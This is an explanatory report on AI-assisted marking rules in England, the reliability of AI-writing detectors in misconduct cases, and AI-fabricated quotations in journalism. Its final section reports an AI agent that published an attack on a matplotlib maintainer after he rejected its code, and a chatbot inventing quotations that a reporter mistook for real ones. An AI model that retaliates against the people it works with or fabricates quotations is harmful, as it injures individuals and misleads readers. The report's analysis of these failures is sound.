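Even if marking software is accurate on average, a student can reasonably expect that a qualified person has judged their essay, that someone can explain the mark, that an appeal will reach a person who can change it, and that nobody has sent the essay to an outside company without authority. More accurate software would leave fewer students needing an explanation or an appeal, but it would not help those it still marked wrongly.

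In England these expectations come from exam regulations, universities' own rules, complaints law and data protection law. Most of these rules give a person some part in marking, but few specify what that person has to do.

### Ofqual's rule and the exam boards' guidance

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) later explained that marking decisions need human judgement, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marks unfair. The ban is based on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews marking, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, so software cannot be an assessor however accurate it is. Computer marking that follows a fixed scheme written by experts is still allowed, because Ofqual does not count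 it as AI.

Ofqual revised the paper in July 2026 and now puts more emphasis on innovation, efficiency and growth. It has kept the ban on using AI as the only marker.

The ban still allows AI to help with marking, particularly in coursework, which the student's own teacher usually marks before the exam board checks a sample. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards, sets common rules for coursework marking. Under its *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), each school must consider data privacy before deciding whether its teachers may use AI to help them mark. A person must still review "all the work in its entirety" and decide what mark it deserves, "regardless of the outcomes of an AI tool". That person remains responsible for the mark.

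Individual boards add their own conditions. Schools and colleges that use the vocational board NCFE do not need its permission to mark with AI, but they must tell the board, according to NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*. They do need permission to put NCFE's intellectual property into an AI model, so a teacher who pastes one of the board's mark schemes into a chatbot without permission could break the rules.

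### The dispute of November 2026

Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, called JCQ's guidance "preposterous" in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. He argued there was no evidence that general chatbots could mark fairly or accurately, that teachers had no training in marking with them, and that the rules did not limit which ones teachers could use. He also thought coursework had become invalid, because students could use AI to write it and teachers to mark it.

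Van Reyk accused the government of contradicting its own regulator. The Education Secretary, Lucy Powell, had told Parliament that she did not believe AI had a place in marking student work. When the dispute broke out, her department took a milder position, saying that AI could reduce teachers' workload if they used it safely, but could not replace their professional judgement in deciding final marks. A teacher who follows JCQ's guidance would satisfy the department's statement but not Powell's. Her remark did not change the rules, so schools can still allow AI help.

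The permission was also older than the dispute suggests. Head Topics calls the guidance new, but JCQ published it on 30 April 2025 and did not list the section on marking among the changes from the previous version.

Ofqual is more worried about students' use of AI. On 18 November it announced that it would soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and English, because it is increasingly hard to tell whether students wrote unsupervised work themselves (Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) gives the reasons). If the changes reduce coursework, teachers will have fewer long essays to mark with AI, but they will still have to decide how to use it in other subjects.

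### What "sole or primary" leaves open

JCQ defended its guidance by saying that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking. The guidance's section on marking rules out AI only as the "sole" marker, and "primary" could mean at least two things. If it means that AI must not mark first, teachers have to form a view before they see the AI mark. If it means that AI must not have the most influence, teachers are allowed to look at the AI mark first, but it is very hard, even for the teacher, to tell how much that mark influenced them.

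A teacher who sees that a chatbot has given an essay 14 out of 20, reads the whole essay and keeps the 14 has complied with JCQ's published wording as long as they would have given 14 anyway, but nobody can check that afterwards. JCQ tells teachers to keep clear records when a student's acknowledged use of AI affects the mark, partly in case of an appeal, but the same section does not tell them to record their own use of AI. JCQ could fix much of this by requiring teachers to record their own mark before they see the AI mark, and to keep both.

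### Reasons and appeals

Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in January 2026 that AI was not ready to be a sole marker because it still made mistakes and was hard to challenge (Schools Week, *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*). He also said that students should be able to ask why they received a mark, and that appeals would be difficult if AI were the primary marker (Heart, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026).

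Appeals would be difficult partly because they give a lot of weight to the first mark. When a student challenges a GCSE or A-level mark, the reviewer can correct an error but cannot change a reasonable mark just because they would have given a different one. This is fair if an examiner thought about the work the first time. If software chose the mark and a person merely approved it, nobody has judged the work before the appeal, yet the reviewer still starts by deferring to the mark. The reviewer should then mark the work afresh.

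Grading the essay again with the same model would not be a real appeal. The models in the Cambridge-led study usually repeated their first mark, so a second run would usually repeat any error in the first.

### Academic judgement

Universities in England and Wales have more protection from outside review than schools do. Courts have long refused to decide what marks students deserve. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), the Court of Appeal said that a judge's opinion on such matters would be "jejune and inappropriate". It still let the student's claim continue because she argued that the university had broken its own rules.

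The Office of the Independent Adjudicator works under a similar limit. In October 2026 Jim Dickinson argued in Wonkhe that universities could lose this limit's protection if they used AI marking and no academic had formed a view of the work. The adjudicator's rules partly support him, because they protect only judgements for which an expert's opinion is "essential". If no expert gave an opinion, it is hard to see what judgement there is to protect. The adjudicator's draft of its new rules goes further and describes academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make.

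The Higher Education Act excludes a complaint only "to the extent that" it relates to "matters of academic judgment". A university could argue that the mark an essay deserves is such a matter, whoever or whatever chose it. The adjudicator can still look at the rest of the complaint, and already treats the facts of a case and the fairness of the marking process as open to review.

Both readings therefore lead to much the same result. The adjudicator could find that nobody qualified had marked the essay and recommend that the university mark it properly, but would not choose the mark itself. A university could no longer dismiss the complaint at the start. The student would have the essay marked properly, but the new mark might be lower.

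More often, an academic will have looked at the AI mark, skimmed the essay and signed. The university will say that the academic exercised judgement, and the student will struggle to prove otherwise. In a case the adjudicator published in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than a detection tool's result. Records from the marking system would be much better evidence. If they showed that a lecturer had approved 40 essays in an hour, the adjudicator would have good reason to doubt that the lecturer had judged any of them.

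### Where the essay goes

University policies address different risks. The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to support marking but not rely on it alone. Deakin University, also in Australia, bars staff from uploading student work to public AI tools. Each rule alone leaves a gap, because a lecturer could follow Melbourne's and still paste essays into a personal ChatGPT account, or follow Deakin's and still accept every mark from a private system the university had paid for.

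Rules on uploading have a legal basis in Europe. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. They may still be personal data after the student's name is deleted if the university can link the script to the student. A university that licenses a tool can limit by contract how long the company keeps the essays and whether it trains models on them. A lecturer using a personal account has usually accepted the company's standard terms. Students also normally own the copyright in their essays.

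### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. The effects of a mark are probably significant enough if it determines whether someone graduates, but not if it is for a weekly quiz.

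"Solely" causes the same problem here as "sole" does in JCQ's guidance. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency sold a bank a score that led the bank to refuse someone a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. A company that sells marks to a university could be in the same position if lecturers nearly always adopt them.

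The UK has since loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone on more grounds than before. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Data protection law therefore does not stop a British university from letting AI mark alone, if a student can get a person to look at the mark afterwards. Ofqual's rule is stricter because it requires a person to be involved before the student gets the mark.

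An institution may think that little human involvement in grading is enough, as English students saw in 2020. When exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, Ofqual used a statistical model that lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned the results within a week. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported at the time that Ofqual denied making automated decisions, on the grounds that teachers and exam board staff took part. Teachers had supplied grades and rankings, but nobody reread a student's work before the model lowered the grade.

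### One essay marked in two orders

Suppose a lecturer marking an essay without help would give it 73, a first. An AI tool gives it 65, a plausible error because AI tends to mark strong essays too low.

If the lecturer marks first, they record 73 and their reasons, then open the AI mark. It is eight marks lower, so they look again. They may find a mistake they had missed and lower their mark, or decide that the AI mark gave too little credit for an unusual argument and keep the 73. If they are unsure, they can ask a colleague. The university then has two independent marks and a record of the reasons for the final one.

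If the lecturer sees the tool's mark of 65 first, they will read the essay to check whether 65 is reasonable. It probably will seem reasonable, because competent markers often differ by several marks. Suppose the lecturer would have given 73 on their own. If seeing the 65 shifts their mark halfway towards it, they will give 69, and the student will miss a first. There will be no record of the 73, because the lecturer never formed that view. The university's data will also show a gap of four marks between the lecturer and the tool instead of eight, so the tool will look twice as accurate as it was.

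This effect, called anchoring, is strong even when people know that the number means nothing. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled three. An AI mark is much more persuasive than a dice roll because it is usually informative and comes with fluent reasons.

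Dickinson describes more direct evidence from teachers, an experiment published in June 2026 in which 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a piece of student work with a wrong mark of five out of ten. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI ended up 22% further from the right mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, the label made no difference. Every teacher saw a wrong mark, so the experiment measures the extra deference to AI rather than the whole effect of seeing a mark first. The result is still worrying because AI tends to mark strong students too harshly.

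In its January 2026 working paper on AI marking, Ofqual recognised the risk of anchoring and noted that marking in parallel avoids it. Marking software could enforce this by hiding the AI mark until the lecturer has submitted their own. Lecturers could still change their mark afterwards, but they would have to do so openly and give a reason.

### Whether AI saves markers time

The case for AI marking starts with workload. Copeland (2026) calculates in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that a lecturer who sets a 1,500-word essay for 50 students and writes 200 words of feedback on each will read and write 85,000 words in total, almost the length of George Orwell's *1984*. Students may wait weeks for the result. Bauckham (2026) accepts in *Ofqual boss* that AI could free up time for teaching, although he does not expect it to take over exam marking soon.

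Supporters also point out that human markers get tired and that their standards drift as they work through a pile. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that AI should be judged on whether it makes assessment fairer and more consistent, not on whether it is perfect. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, cites a project where AI agreed with moderated human marks more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of responses and referred uncertain ones to people. It does not name the project or define agreement, so the figure is hard to compare with the university studies. But the argument is a good one, because tiredness already affects the marks students get.

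Marking first and then consulting AI does not save the lecturer any marking time. Ofqual's working paper similarly finds "no efficiency gain" when AI marks first and a person properly reviews every response. Having AI mark first saves time mainly when the person does less thinking.

Lecturers can more easily save time on parts of marking other than reading. At 250 words a minute, reading Copeland's 50 essays takes five hours. If a lecturer spends half an hour on each essay, the whole job takes 25 hours, most of it spent judging the essays and writing feedback. AI could turn the lecturer's brief notes into readable feedback without choosing the mark. Copeland worries that students lose their lecturer's expertise when AI drafts feedback with little involvement from the lecturer, but here the lecturer supplies the points. AI could also second-mark every script, whereas many universities now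 check only a sample. Bauckham supports a similar use because he thinks AI can help find odd patterns in examiners' marking.

Ofqual's ban does not cover practice work, because such work does not count towards a qualification. A wrong mark on a mock essay does little lasting harm, and a student who gets comments the same evening can use them while the essay is fresh in their mind.

### Marking as professional learning

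New Zealand's Post Primary Teachers' Association gives a reason for teachers to keep marking that is unrelated to errors. According to a paper presented at its conference and reported by the Otago Daily Times, teachers learn the standard by marking because they see how students respond and what examiners expect. The paper adds that marking is how many teachers "know" their students.

The scoring fault in Massachusetts supports this. The teachers in Lowell noticed the wrong scores because they knew how their pupils wrote. If teachers stopped marking, they would become worse at noticing when the software failed and at hearing appeals against it. The exam board City & Guilds seems to share this concern. Its *Using AI with confidence* includes "knowing your learners" among its four sets of requirements for AI-assisted marking, alongside accuracy, privacy and transparency.

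The argument has limits. A teacher probably learns a lot from the first 20 essays on a topic, much less from the next 100, and almost nothing from marking spelling tests. Unions also have an interest in protecting paid work. But the association wants a hybrid in which AI assists with marking and teachers stay in control. Many of its members think AI marking is inevitable, and some are "all for it" because it would save administrative time.

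The Independent's *AI learning tools ‘different’ to phones in schools* reports that British unions have asked for a say at every stage of AI adoption in education. The government is spending £23 million to expand tests of education technology, partly to see whether it reduces teachers' workload. Those tests would be more useful if they also recorded how often teachers changed an AI mark and whether the teachers had written down their own mark first.

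## AI-detection scores as evidence of cheating

Universities also use software to decide which essays to investigate for cheating. An AI detector scores how closely an essay resembles machine-written text. Unlike plagiarism software, it can't point to a source, because a chatbot usually produces new text that isn't in any database.

### What a detector measures

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

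$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means each token was, on average, about as hard to guess as a choice between 20 equally likely ones. Chatbots favour likely tokens, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Plain prose by someone with a small vocabulary can also have low perplexity, so detectors that rely on this measure may mistake the work of students writing in a second language for AI text.

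GPTZero, a commercial detector, uses a text's perplexity and how much that perplexity varies across the text, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai train classifiers on examples of human and AI writing. A classifier learns whatever patterns separate the two sets, which may include features of style that also appear in honest students' work.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that "98% AI-generated" could mean either the probability that AI wrote the essay or the fraction of the text that looks machine-written. Turnitin, which many universities already use to find plagiarism, splits an essay into overlapping segments and gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, according to The Hawk, a student newspaper in Philadelphia. The percentage that staff see is the share of the text that the software flagged, as the University of Melbourne's *Advice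 for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains. A panel would therefore be wrong to read a score of 100% as certainty of guilt, because it means only that Turnitin flagged the whole essay.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, AI wrote 100 of the essays, and a detector catches 80% of those. If its false positive rate is 1%, it flags 80 AI-written essays and 9 of the 900 that students wrote, so 80 of its 89 flags are right. That share changes a lot with the false positive rate and the amount of cheating.

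| Machine-written essays | False positive rate | Caught | Innocent students flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 4% | 80 | 36 | 69% |
| 20 | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |

In general, if AI wrote a share $p$ of the essays, the detector catches a share $s$ of those, and its false positive rate is $f$, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}.$$

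The first and third rows describe the same detector, but its flags are less trustworthy in the third only because fewer students cheated. A 1% false positive rate therefore doesn't mean a flagged student is 99% likely to be guilty. A university can't work out the true figure without knowing how common cheating is in that class, and it rarely knows this.

Many universities decide misconduct cases by asking whether the student more likely than not broke the rules. A 62% chance of guilt would meet that standard, so a panel that applied it mechanically could punish all 26 flagged students in the third row, even though about ten of them would be innocent. This is the same problem as in Cohen's rodeo, because the 62% depends on how many other people cheated.

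A flag is still some evidence of cheating. If a detector flags 80% of machine-written essays and 1% of honest ones, a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 80. If it flags 4% of honest essays, a flag multiplies the odds by only 20. A convincing set of drafts can bring the odds back down, so a panel has to consider both the flag and the drafts.

The calculation also assumes that every honest student has the same risk of being falsely flagged. A detector may repeatedly flag a student whose ordinary prose resembles AI text, even if its average false-positive rate is low.

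### Second-language writers

The best-known figures on this risk come from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, according to *Who Wrote This?*. The share flagged fell to 11.6% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, so AI assistance made the essays look more human. The sample was small, as *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes, and the results may not apply to current detectors.

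The best newer evidence is much more reassuring. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Three years of these applications predate the spread of ChatGPT, so any flag on them was almost certainly a mistake. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of those applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%, although each had submitted about five essays. The researchers found no evidence that international applicants or people who had taken an English test were wrongly flagged more often.

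That result makes it misleading to cite the 61% figure for today's commercial detectors. But Isley and colleagues counted only essays that GPTZero rated as AI-written with high confidence. When they also counted lower-confidence ratings and essays it classed as mixed, its false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably also write better English than many first-year students.

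False positive rates vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available research detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers before ChatGPT. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, flagged almost none of them. Log-rank, which relies on how predictable each token is, flagged all of them. Professional human editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study did not cover Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram, and one of its authors works for the company that edited the manuscripts. Still, a lecturer who checks an essay with an unfamiliar free detector could be using one at either extreme.

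### Tests on other writing

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) audited commercial detectors on several kinds of text. The Decoder reports that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, and that GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged 1% or less of longer human texts but struggled with very short ones. Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

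Epoch AI tested the versions of three AI detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages that 99 established writers had written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, most of them fiction. Even with no errors in 495 passages, a detector's true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%, or higher if passages by the same writer tend to get the same result. All three detectors caught nearly all the passages AI wrote from a simple prompt. When the AI had five samples of a writer's work to imitate, they missed 10% to 18% of its passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

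Developers' own figures are lower still. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives its false positive rate on academic essays as 0.004%, or one in 25,000. In the admissions study, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3% of applicants, each with five essays. That implies a rate of about 0.06% per essay, which is very low but 15 times the company's figure. Pangram also reports that Turnitin claims a rate of 0.51%. At that rate, a university that receives 100,000 honest papers a year would wrongly flag about 500. Turnitin is the detector in most of the cases below, but none of these independent tests covered it, so they don't show whether its figure is right.

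### Essays edited with AI

Detectors are much less reliable for judging whether a student broke the rules when those rules allow some AI help. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of academic paper abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

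The researchers call these light edits, but they asked Gemini to rewrite the prose, which allowed it to do more than correct grammar. A university that allows only proofreading might reasonably object to some of the results. Pangram was also right in one sense, since AI had produced much of the wording. But a panel can't tell from Pangram's result whether the argument was the student's own.

*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports similar evidence for Arabic. In its tests, Originality.ai's accuracy on human-written articles fell from 92% to 12% after certain models had polished them slightly.

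Karr and colleagues then ran the AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a "humanizer", software sold to disguise AI text. Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the results. A student who openly polishes their own work with AI may therefore be more likely to be accused than one who has AI write the whole essay and then runs it through a humanizer.

### *Newby v. Adelphi University*

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from the university's autism support programme. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated, and Oelze wrote that it lacked the voice he associated with Newby "(or any college student)", according to Newsday. The two later disagreed about whether Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant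 with AI features.

Newby denied using AI and sent the university results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written. Michael LaCombe, the academic integrity officer, told Newby that he had broken the rules and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze emailed Newby to say he had expected LaCombe's team to reach its own decision, and suggested that Newby object again. Newby appealed, and LaCombe, who had issued the original decision, rejected the appeal.

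Adelphi's code of conduct required a "preponderance" of the relevant information, meaning that misconduct had to be more likely than not. The court did not decide for itself whether the evidence met that standard, because New York judges ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules.

On 28 January 2026, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) ruled for Newby, annulling the finding against him and ordering Adelphi to clear his record. She held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation, that LaCombe had failed to consider the other detectors' results, and that the university had denied Newby the adviser he was entitled to under its code. She also held that an appeal to the person who issued the decision was not meaningful.

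Marber did not decide who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin is. Detector scores are weak evidence of either guilt or innocence, but a panel that believes one detector's high score over low scores from two others ought to explain why. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs, which few students could afford.

A university can win a case over alleged AI cheating without using a detector. The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, after deciding that his exam answers did not match his earlier writing and contained ideas from outside the course. A federal court dismissed his claim in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal, according to Steptoe's guidance for universities. The ruling concerned the fairness of the process, so it doesn't prove that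 he cheated.

### Decisions of the Office of the Independent Adjudicator

In England and Wales, the university has to prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities. *AI and academic misconduct*, published by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator in July 2025, describes the case of an international student whose assignment Turnitin had flagged. The university questioned the student about the work in a viva (an oral examination). A panel then found that the student had used AI without acknowledging it and had colluded with another person. It made the student retake the module and cut their overall degree mark by 10%.

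The university said the student had admitted in the viva to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but the transcript recorded no such admission. The student had said they used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The university had not looked at the student's notes and drafts, although its own procedures included this step. It had also not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The adjudicator partly upheld the complaint and told the university to reconsider.

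The adjudicator left the collusion finding in place because the student had received more help than the university's proofreading policy allowed. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) retells the case as an argument for suspending detection but omits the collusion, which makes the student look more clearly innocent than the adjudicator's account does.

The case of an autistic student is better evidence of a false accusation. A panel compared an essay with some of the student's other work, decided that AI had written large sections and gave it zero. The student replied that the software had wrongly flagged an earlier essay too. The OIA upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the student's plans and preparation, and had not shared some of the work it used for comparison. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

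In another case, the main evidence was that a postgraduate's essay cited references that did not exist. This is much stronger evidence than a detection score because anyone can look the references up. But the student supplied earlier drafts and what they said were the correct sources, and the university did not explain why it rejected them. It eventually offered to reconsider the case, and the OIA recorded the complaint as settled.

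The OIA also sides with universities. In one case, it let a mark of zero stand after a student admitted in a viva that AI had helped write their dissertation, which they had not declared on the submission form. The university had considered the student's notes and heard their explanation, and its policy clearly covered what they had done.

### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents described by Y94 (2025), a radio station. One nursing student spent six months under investigation with "results withheld" on her transcript while applying for graduate jobs. Students bore the burden of proof, and a case could depend on a single AI-generated report, according to NDTV.

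Some headlines gave the impression that the university had wrongly accused all 6,000. Its deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said that investigators had dismissed about a quarter of referrals. The dismissal rate doesn't measure the detector's error rate, because some guilty students may have persuaded investigators to clear them, and some innocent ones may have had no drafts to show in their defence. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

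### What a fair process needs

The OIA's *Casework note* says universities should tell the student in writing what they may have done wrong and why staff suspect it. They should also send all the evidence, including any detector report, early enough for the student to prepare. In another of the 2025 cases, a university showed the student none of its evidence before the viva, then relied on the viva alone. A student in that position can't point out that a flagged passage came from the assignment brief or that an earlier essay was written for a different kind of task.

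A student accused of cheating needs a chance to show how they did the work. Notes, earlier drafts and the file's editing history can help, as can a conversation about the content if the university allows for the months that may have passed. One autistic student could not attend a panel because of anxiety, depression and a bereavement, so universities should also accept written answers. A student who answers poorly in conversation may only have forgotten the material, while one who cheated may answer well after studying the essay.

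Finally, a person has to weigh the whole record and give reasons for the finding and the penalty. Teachers' impressions are not a very reliable way to identify AI writing. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely 100 essays were to be AI-written. Given one AI-written and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the detection score can also pull a teacher's judgement towards it, so a university could have a second academic assess the essay and drafts without seeing the score.

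### Whether universities can do without detectors

The best argument for keeping detectors is that much cheating would otherwise go unpunished. In the admissions study, 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, although they had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. Honest applicants competed against them for places. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it would be "very counterproductive" if students learned that they could use AI to get top grades. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* recommends training and responsible use over banning detectors outright.

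Detectors also save time. A 15-minute conversation with each of 1,000 students would take 250 hours, while talking to the 89 flagged students in the first example would take about 22. The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin's detector this way. Its deputy vice-chancellor told the student publication Farrago that a report alone "is not a sufficient basis for an allegation of misconduct". Students and tutors interviewed there said staff often fail to distinguish a flag from evidence. Calling in some unflagged students at random would help, because an invitation to discuss an essay would no longer amount to an accusation.

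Other universities have stopped using AI detectors. Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's in September 2025, and Curtin in Australia did the same in January 2026, according to Aformeziem. Students can still have AI write unsupervised essays, however. Universities can instead have students write under supervision, often by hand, or question them in person about their work. Either gives much better evidence of what a student can do alone than a detector's score on a finished essay.

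The obstacle to credible alternatives is mostly money. Aformeziem conceded that they all require more staff time per student. Charles Knight, commenting on Aformeziem's article, compared the take-home essay to a mass-produced hamburger and argued that none of the proposed fixes, such as collecting notes and documentation, works. He has a point, because a chatbot can write notes and drafts too. James Brusseau of Pace University told Newsday that AI could now run oral exams, but the dispute would then be about whether AI can mark the answers rather than who wrote the essay.

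Supervised exams also can't replace every other kind of assessment. A three-hour exam won't show whether a student can plan a long piece of research, and oral exams are hard on anxious students and on those who speak English less well than they write it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the long essay but base part of its mark on a short supervised task about the same material. Every student would then have to show some understanding in person, and staff would have a sample of unaided writing to compare with the essay if they had doubts.

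## Quotations, facts and authors in journalism

Journalists usually have an original to check against, whereas a university that suspects an essay rarely does. A quotation comes from a recording, an email or a published text, and an editor can telephone the person named in a byline. Editors could have caught most of the newsroom failures of 2025 and 2026 before publication, often within minutes, by making these checks.

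AI can enter a story at five points, and each needs a different comparison.

| Where AI enters | What to compare | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Finding material | Each fact the tool reports | The document, recording or person it came from |
| Extracting quotations | Every word inside quotation marks | The recording or the published text |
| Drafting | Each claim in the draft | The reporter's notes and sources |
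| Editing | The edited version, especially its quotations | The version the reporter approved |
| Accepting outside work | The author, and the people and places in the article | Records and contacts that the author did not supply |

A reporter who asks a chatbot what a minister said last month gets a reference to a source and an account of what it says. Even if the account is wrong, the reference can be useful if the reporter opens the source. Hilke Schellmann, who tested AI tools for the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) in August 2025, found some of them adequate for summarising meetings but called the tools' research results a disaster.

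Software that drafts from a reporter's own material has less to invent, but it can still get that material wrong. CJR reports that evening roundups at the *Sacramento Bee*, made with an AI tool from the paper's owner, McClatchy, mixed up the days of the week. An opinion column is harder to check because the writer also vouches for holding the opinion, and no document can confirm that. The German broadcaster DW reports that the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* took down AI-supported opinion pieces by its writer Casdorff while it investigated a breach of its guidelines.

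AI software asked to tighten a reporter's article may also tighten the quotations, so someone has to check them again afterwards. Some newsrooms prefer to ban AI editing. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT while editing them, according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*.

Human editing does not reliably catch invented quotations either. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) admits he later learned that 26 of its quotations were faulty. An editor improving the prose checks how well each sentence fits the ones around it, and an invented quotation usually fits well.

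### Ars Technica

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps to maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library. Shambaugh had rejected code from an account that he identified as an AI agent, and the account had then published an attack on him. He wrote about this on his blog, but some of the quotations that the article attributed to the blog did not appear there. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, one of these was a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

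Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the article, said on Bluesky that he had COVID and was finishing the story in bed with a fever. He tried to extract exact passages from the blog with an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool failed because its content policy conflicted with the post's description of harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. He did not check the quotations against the blog, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

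Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* gives a different version, in which the website's code blocked Claude and Edwards then asked ChatGPT to collect quotations from the site. The difference matters because a chatbot that can't open a page has no text to quote. On Edwards's account, ChatGPT had the whole text and still produced sentences that were not in it, much as it produced police testimony that was not in the transcript Stephen Aarons gave it. Edwards is the better source, although he had a high fever at the time. If he is right, giving a chatbot the source text does not by itself prevent false quotations.

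Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words. The site pulled the article later that Friday, according to 404 Media, though TheWrap says it was removed two days after publication. On 15 February the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a retraction. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), he called the fabricated quotations "a serious failure of our standards", wrote that a review of recent work had found no other problems, and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. He did not list the false quotations, so a reader who remembered the article could not tell from the note which lines to disregard.

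Fisher wrote that the site bans AI-generated material unless it is clearly labelled and there for demonstration. That rule covers what the site publishes, but Edwards's mistake happened earlier, in his notes, and he says he believed he was using Shambaugh's words. A reporter can break the rule this way without knowing it. An instruction to find each quotation in the original before filing would have given him a specific check to carry out, which for a blog post takes a text search.

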